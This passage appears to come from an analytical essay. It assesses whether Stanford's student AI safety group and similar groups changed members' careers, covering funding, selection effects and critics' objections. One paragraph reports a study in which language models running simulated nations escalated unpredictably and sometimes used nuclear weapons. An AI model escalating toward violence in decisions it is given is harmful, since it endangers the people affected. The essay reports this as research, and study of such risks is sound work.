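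The group's website was still online in March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *What is AI Safety* stored a copy of one page. The page offers beginners a short reading list and career guides from 80,000 Hours, which advises on high-impact careers. The first item on the reading list is a Vox article from December 2018, nearly four years before ChatGPT, so the organisers had probably not revised the page for some time.

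Stanford itself now teaches some of what SAIA's seminar used to cover. In autumn 2025 the university ran an AI safety course with lectures, quizzes and a final project. According to the course schedule (Stanford, 2025), the early weeks covered reward functions, human preferences and ways of validating AI systems. Students can therefore take an introduction for credit instead of a student-led seminar, though a lecture course doesn't replace regular meetings about a career.

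The subject can also draw a crowd without a student club. About 200 people came to hear Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, on 9 November 2026, at an event sponsored by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon told technically minded students they had about a year to contribute at the leading AI companies before AI took over improving itself. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us."

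In 2022 Mukobi expected that the field might have room for even more people in four years, when that autumn's first-year students would be graduating. Coxon's timetable is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, students who join a reading group now will finish their degrees too late for most technical work. SAIA's plan provided for governance careers, but it put students on the technical course unless they thought governance would suit them better.

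## What came of it for members, and how far the funding explains it

Mukobi judged SAIA mainly by how many careers it changed, while also considering members' skill, the community and the group's reputation. To build that reputation, he hoped for papers at mainstream machine learning conferences, prizes in open research contests, and several graduates a year taking well-paid jobs at top alignment organisations. Outsiders could check most of these, but SAIA does not seem to have published a count of any of them.

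### What the record shows for SAIA's members

A limited search found no paper that credits SAIA or came from one of its projects, and no job or fellowship that a member or the group has publicly attributed to it. The search did not cover members' biographies or most of the group's website, where such claims are most likely to appear. SAIA's forum profile lists no outcomes.

| Kind of evidence | Cases found | Details |
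|---|---|---|
| Papers that credit SAIA or came from its projects | 0 | – |
| Papers by someone publicly linked to SAIA, with no known credit to the group | 3 | All co-written by Mukobi |
| Jobs or fellowships publicly linked to SAIA's help | 0 | – |
| Grants for which the funder cited work at SAIA | 1 | Mukobi's master's tuition |
| Students who completed the discussion courses | 100 by July 2023 | Later careers unknown |

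All the cases with a name attached are the founder's, and Mukobi publicly calls himself SAIA's president.

Two of his papers are substantial research. One of them, *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), proposes a simpler way to train language models on human preferences than the usual reinforcement learning, which is difficult to tune. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the first model learns from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When the researchers varied the settings, scores improved in 85.4% of runs with the new method and 15.0% with reinforcement learning, but the new method took about six times as long to run. They acknowledged that an easier method might also speed up investment in advanced chatbots.

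*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations for 14 turns. All five models tested showed some tendency to escalate, often unpredictably, and three sometimes used nuclear weapons. The third paper, which Rivera and colleagues cite, tested how well language models cooperate in a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

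Rivera and colleagues acknowledge SERI, among others, for part of one co-author's funding, and do not mention SAIA. Open Philanthropy funded SERI, so its money is easier to connect to this paper through SERI than through SAIA.

Mukobi is also a poor test of what SAIA does for its members, because he was convinced of the danger from AI before the group existed. He told Tiku that when he first heard of the danger, during a gap year in the pandemic, he found it hard to believe and was more concerned with animal welfare. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient, according to the Anchorage Daily News. SAIA probably gave him experience and something to show a funder, as the tuition grant suggests.

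Open Philanthropy's funding also can't account for everything SAIA did in its first year, because Mukobi's grant from EAIF came first. Some of the 100 students may have finished courses that were funded by EAIF or run by volunteers.

The alumni page of Stanford EA, the club that SAIA split from, also does not show what SAIA's members went on to do. It lists careers for two former Stanford EA members. One graduated in 2023 and researched AI policy at the think tanks GovAI and RAND. The other finished a master's degree in 2020, two years before SAIA began. The page does not connect either of them with SAIA, and its other alumni entries are unfilled templates.

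### Why a count of placements overstates the effect

Even a long list of members with jobs in AI safety would not show how many of them SAIA had brought into the field, because some may have planned to work on AI safety before they joined. In a hypothetical group of 24 core members, for example, twelve might have joined with that plan and twelve might have been merely curious.

| Members | Number | Enter the field | Would have entered anyway | Difference made |
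|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already committed | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Curious | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The group could truthfully report eight placements, even though it changed only three careers. If it then filled all 24 places with committed students who did as well as the first twelve, it would report twelve placements but change only two careers. A funder that rewarded placements would therefore encourage the group to select committed students, even though doing so would change fewer careers.

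SAIA's plan let some students skip the reading group, and some of them already intended to work on alignment. Those who did might still need advice and company, but they would count as placements if they later found jobs in the field.

At the $34,500 to $55,500 estimated earlier for a year of Mukobi's plan, eight placements would cost about $4,300 to $6,900 each, well under half the earlier figure for each of three changed careers. Even that earlier figure assumes the group would not have existed without the money. If unpaid organisers would have run a smaller group that still brought in two of those three people, the funding would account for only the third, at the full cost of the year. Some organisers could not have worked without a stipend, but the Berkeley students began without a grant.

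The field may also gain less than the student does. If someone from Stanford takes a fellowship place that would otherwise have gone to a nearly equal applicant, the field gains only the difference between them. On the other hand, a count made after a year will miss people who change careers later.

To correct for selection, a group would need records from before students joined. It could ask every applicant how likely they were to work on AI safety, and ask again one and three years later, including those who dropped out or were turned away. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among the borderline ones at random. Any later difference in careers between those admitted and those turned away in that draw, beyond what chance would produce, would then be due to the group. One group would have too few students for a clear answer, but Kairos could pool results from many.

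That would measure the effect of the groups, but measuring the effect of the funding would require comparing groups with and without it. Open Philanthropy made a rough comparison possible in January 2025, when it stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate organisers but kept them for graduate students. Because the two kinds of organiser differ in other ways, the comparison would also need data on how their groups were doing before the change.

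### What similar groups report

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs in the 2025–26 academic year, a result its organisers called an outlier. They accepted about 170 people into their introductory courses that year. These figures don't give a reliable placement rate, because some of those placed may have joined earlier or as organisers.

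Almost everyone from the group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. The organisers concluded that they should spend most of their time on a few highly motivated people. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the group mainly attracted people who were going into the field anyway. In the autumn, the group rejected about 160 of 244 applications, and the organisers acknowledged that they had missed several great people for lack of capacity. The group could learn more by finding out what the rejected applicants did next, though the comparison would be imperfect.

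The organisers' list of opportunities is also mixed. It includes an Anthropic fellowship, the AI testing organisation METR, Georgia's House of Representatives, projects with SPAR and one or more grants from "CG", presumably Coefficient Giving. If so, the organisers counted money from a major backer of student groups among the results of running one.

In their post, SAIA's organizers acknowledged that only two of about 40 people in their self-study cohorts still worked with the group. They expected two of six research projects to produce a publishable result. One commenter on the post wrote that the group had played "a substantial role" in introducing them to the subject, and that they had gone on to pursue AI safety full-time. This is one person's recollection, and no similar statement about SAIA has turned up.

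Lucy and Josh, who founded the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, came closer to measuring an effect. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they reported that about seven former participants were working in AI safety after the group's first year, apparently 2024–25, when about 50 people took part in its programmes. They guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of these career decisions.

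They also asked students in their technical course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 replies at the first session to 3.69 among 16 at the last, while the median stayed at 3.5. This small rise may not show that anyone changed their mind. The replies were anonymous, so nobody can match the two sets. If the last 16 replies all came from students who had also answered at the first session, and the six who left had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their departure alone would account for the whole rise.

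Josh had started the group partly because he hoped that students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. He took the survey as evidence against this. He gave several possible reasons, including that paid jobs in the field were scarce and very competitive, that the university had few interested academics, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. The lack of interested academics is less of a problem at Stanford, but the scarcity of jobs raises a difficulty for Mukobi's plan, which assumed that the field was short of talented people. Jobs and talent can both be scarce if employers want researchers with more experience than a student group can supply.

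In October 2026, MIT AI Alignment's website listed 43 papers by members and alumni, along with more than 300 active members. The group did not claim that the papers resulted from its work. It admits people who have equivalent experience but haven't taken its introductory course, including some from outside MIT, so some of the authors may have been doing research before they joined. If SAIA counted papers by members and alumni in the same way, it could claim at least the three by Mukobi. MIT's group may well have helped with some of the 43, since it gives members free computing and an office that is open day and night. But it has had far more documented funding than SAIA.

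Organisers may be among those who benefit most from these groups. Georgia Tech's group recruited one student as an organiser within about a week of a chance dinner, and that student is now chief of staff at METR. Some of the British Columbia team first connected with the wider field through organising. A stipend may therefore also help an organiser get started in AI safety, a benefit that a count of ordinary members would leave out. But organisers are usually the keenest students in a group, so they are the most likely to have entered the field without a stipend.

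### The complaint that donors steer students

Some critics object to the groups' purpose, regardless of how many careers they change. In Tiku's July 2023 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, said that the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". Gebru and others argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and the use of artists' work without payment. Tiku presented the student groups as part of an effort by wealthy donors to get talented students to prioritize rogue AI over other threats.

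Paul Edwards, who helped lead SERI, worried more specifically that members of the movement were using online forums as a substitute for peer review. He described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." Mukobi's plan gives this some support. He wrote that, to protect the group's reputation, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". A student who learned about AI risk mainly from SAIA might therefore have heard little from the academics best placed to disagree.

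Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that present harms deserved a robust response, but that both they and the more speculative dangers came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the speculative dangers because too few others were doing so, and compared this to its work on pandemics before the coronavirus. On Lizka's forum thread, Aaron Gertler added that people do not treat concern about large rises in sea level as a distraction from today's extreme weather, and that the same safeguards might help with both kinds of AI harm.

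This is a fair answer to the claim that the two concerns must compete, and it works well for a lending algorithm that is biased by accident. It works less well for the use of artists' work without payment, since a company that trains a model on that work does so deliberately. It also leaves open whether donors should have so much influence over which risks students spend their time on.

In the same thread, Jeff Kaufman objected that Tiku had called rogue AI "purely hypothetical" while treating autonomous weapons, one of Edwards's concerns, as a serious danger. Kaufman argued that anything capable of wiping out humanity was hypothetical too.

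Edwards's position suggests that the money did not buy agreement, at least from a professional academic. Open Philanthropy had given SERI well over a million dollars, but he told a national newspaper that an AI takeover was "not happening". By then he had come to believe, because of ChatGPT, that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he still considered climate change the bigger threat. Students who depend on a funder for stipends and introductions may find it harder to disagree.

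Some direct evidence of organisers steering a group comes from British Columbia. Lucy and Josh had opened their group to people worried about any harm from AI, but most members wanted to talk more about present-day risks than the founders had intended. They later focused the programmes on extreme risks, against the wishes of most members, and advised other organisers who wanted that focus to start small and establish it in the group's culture before expanding. But their survey suggests that the course, at least, did little to change what students planned to do with their lives.
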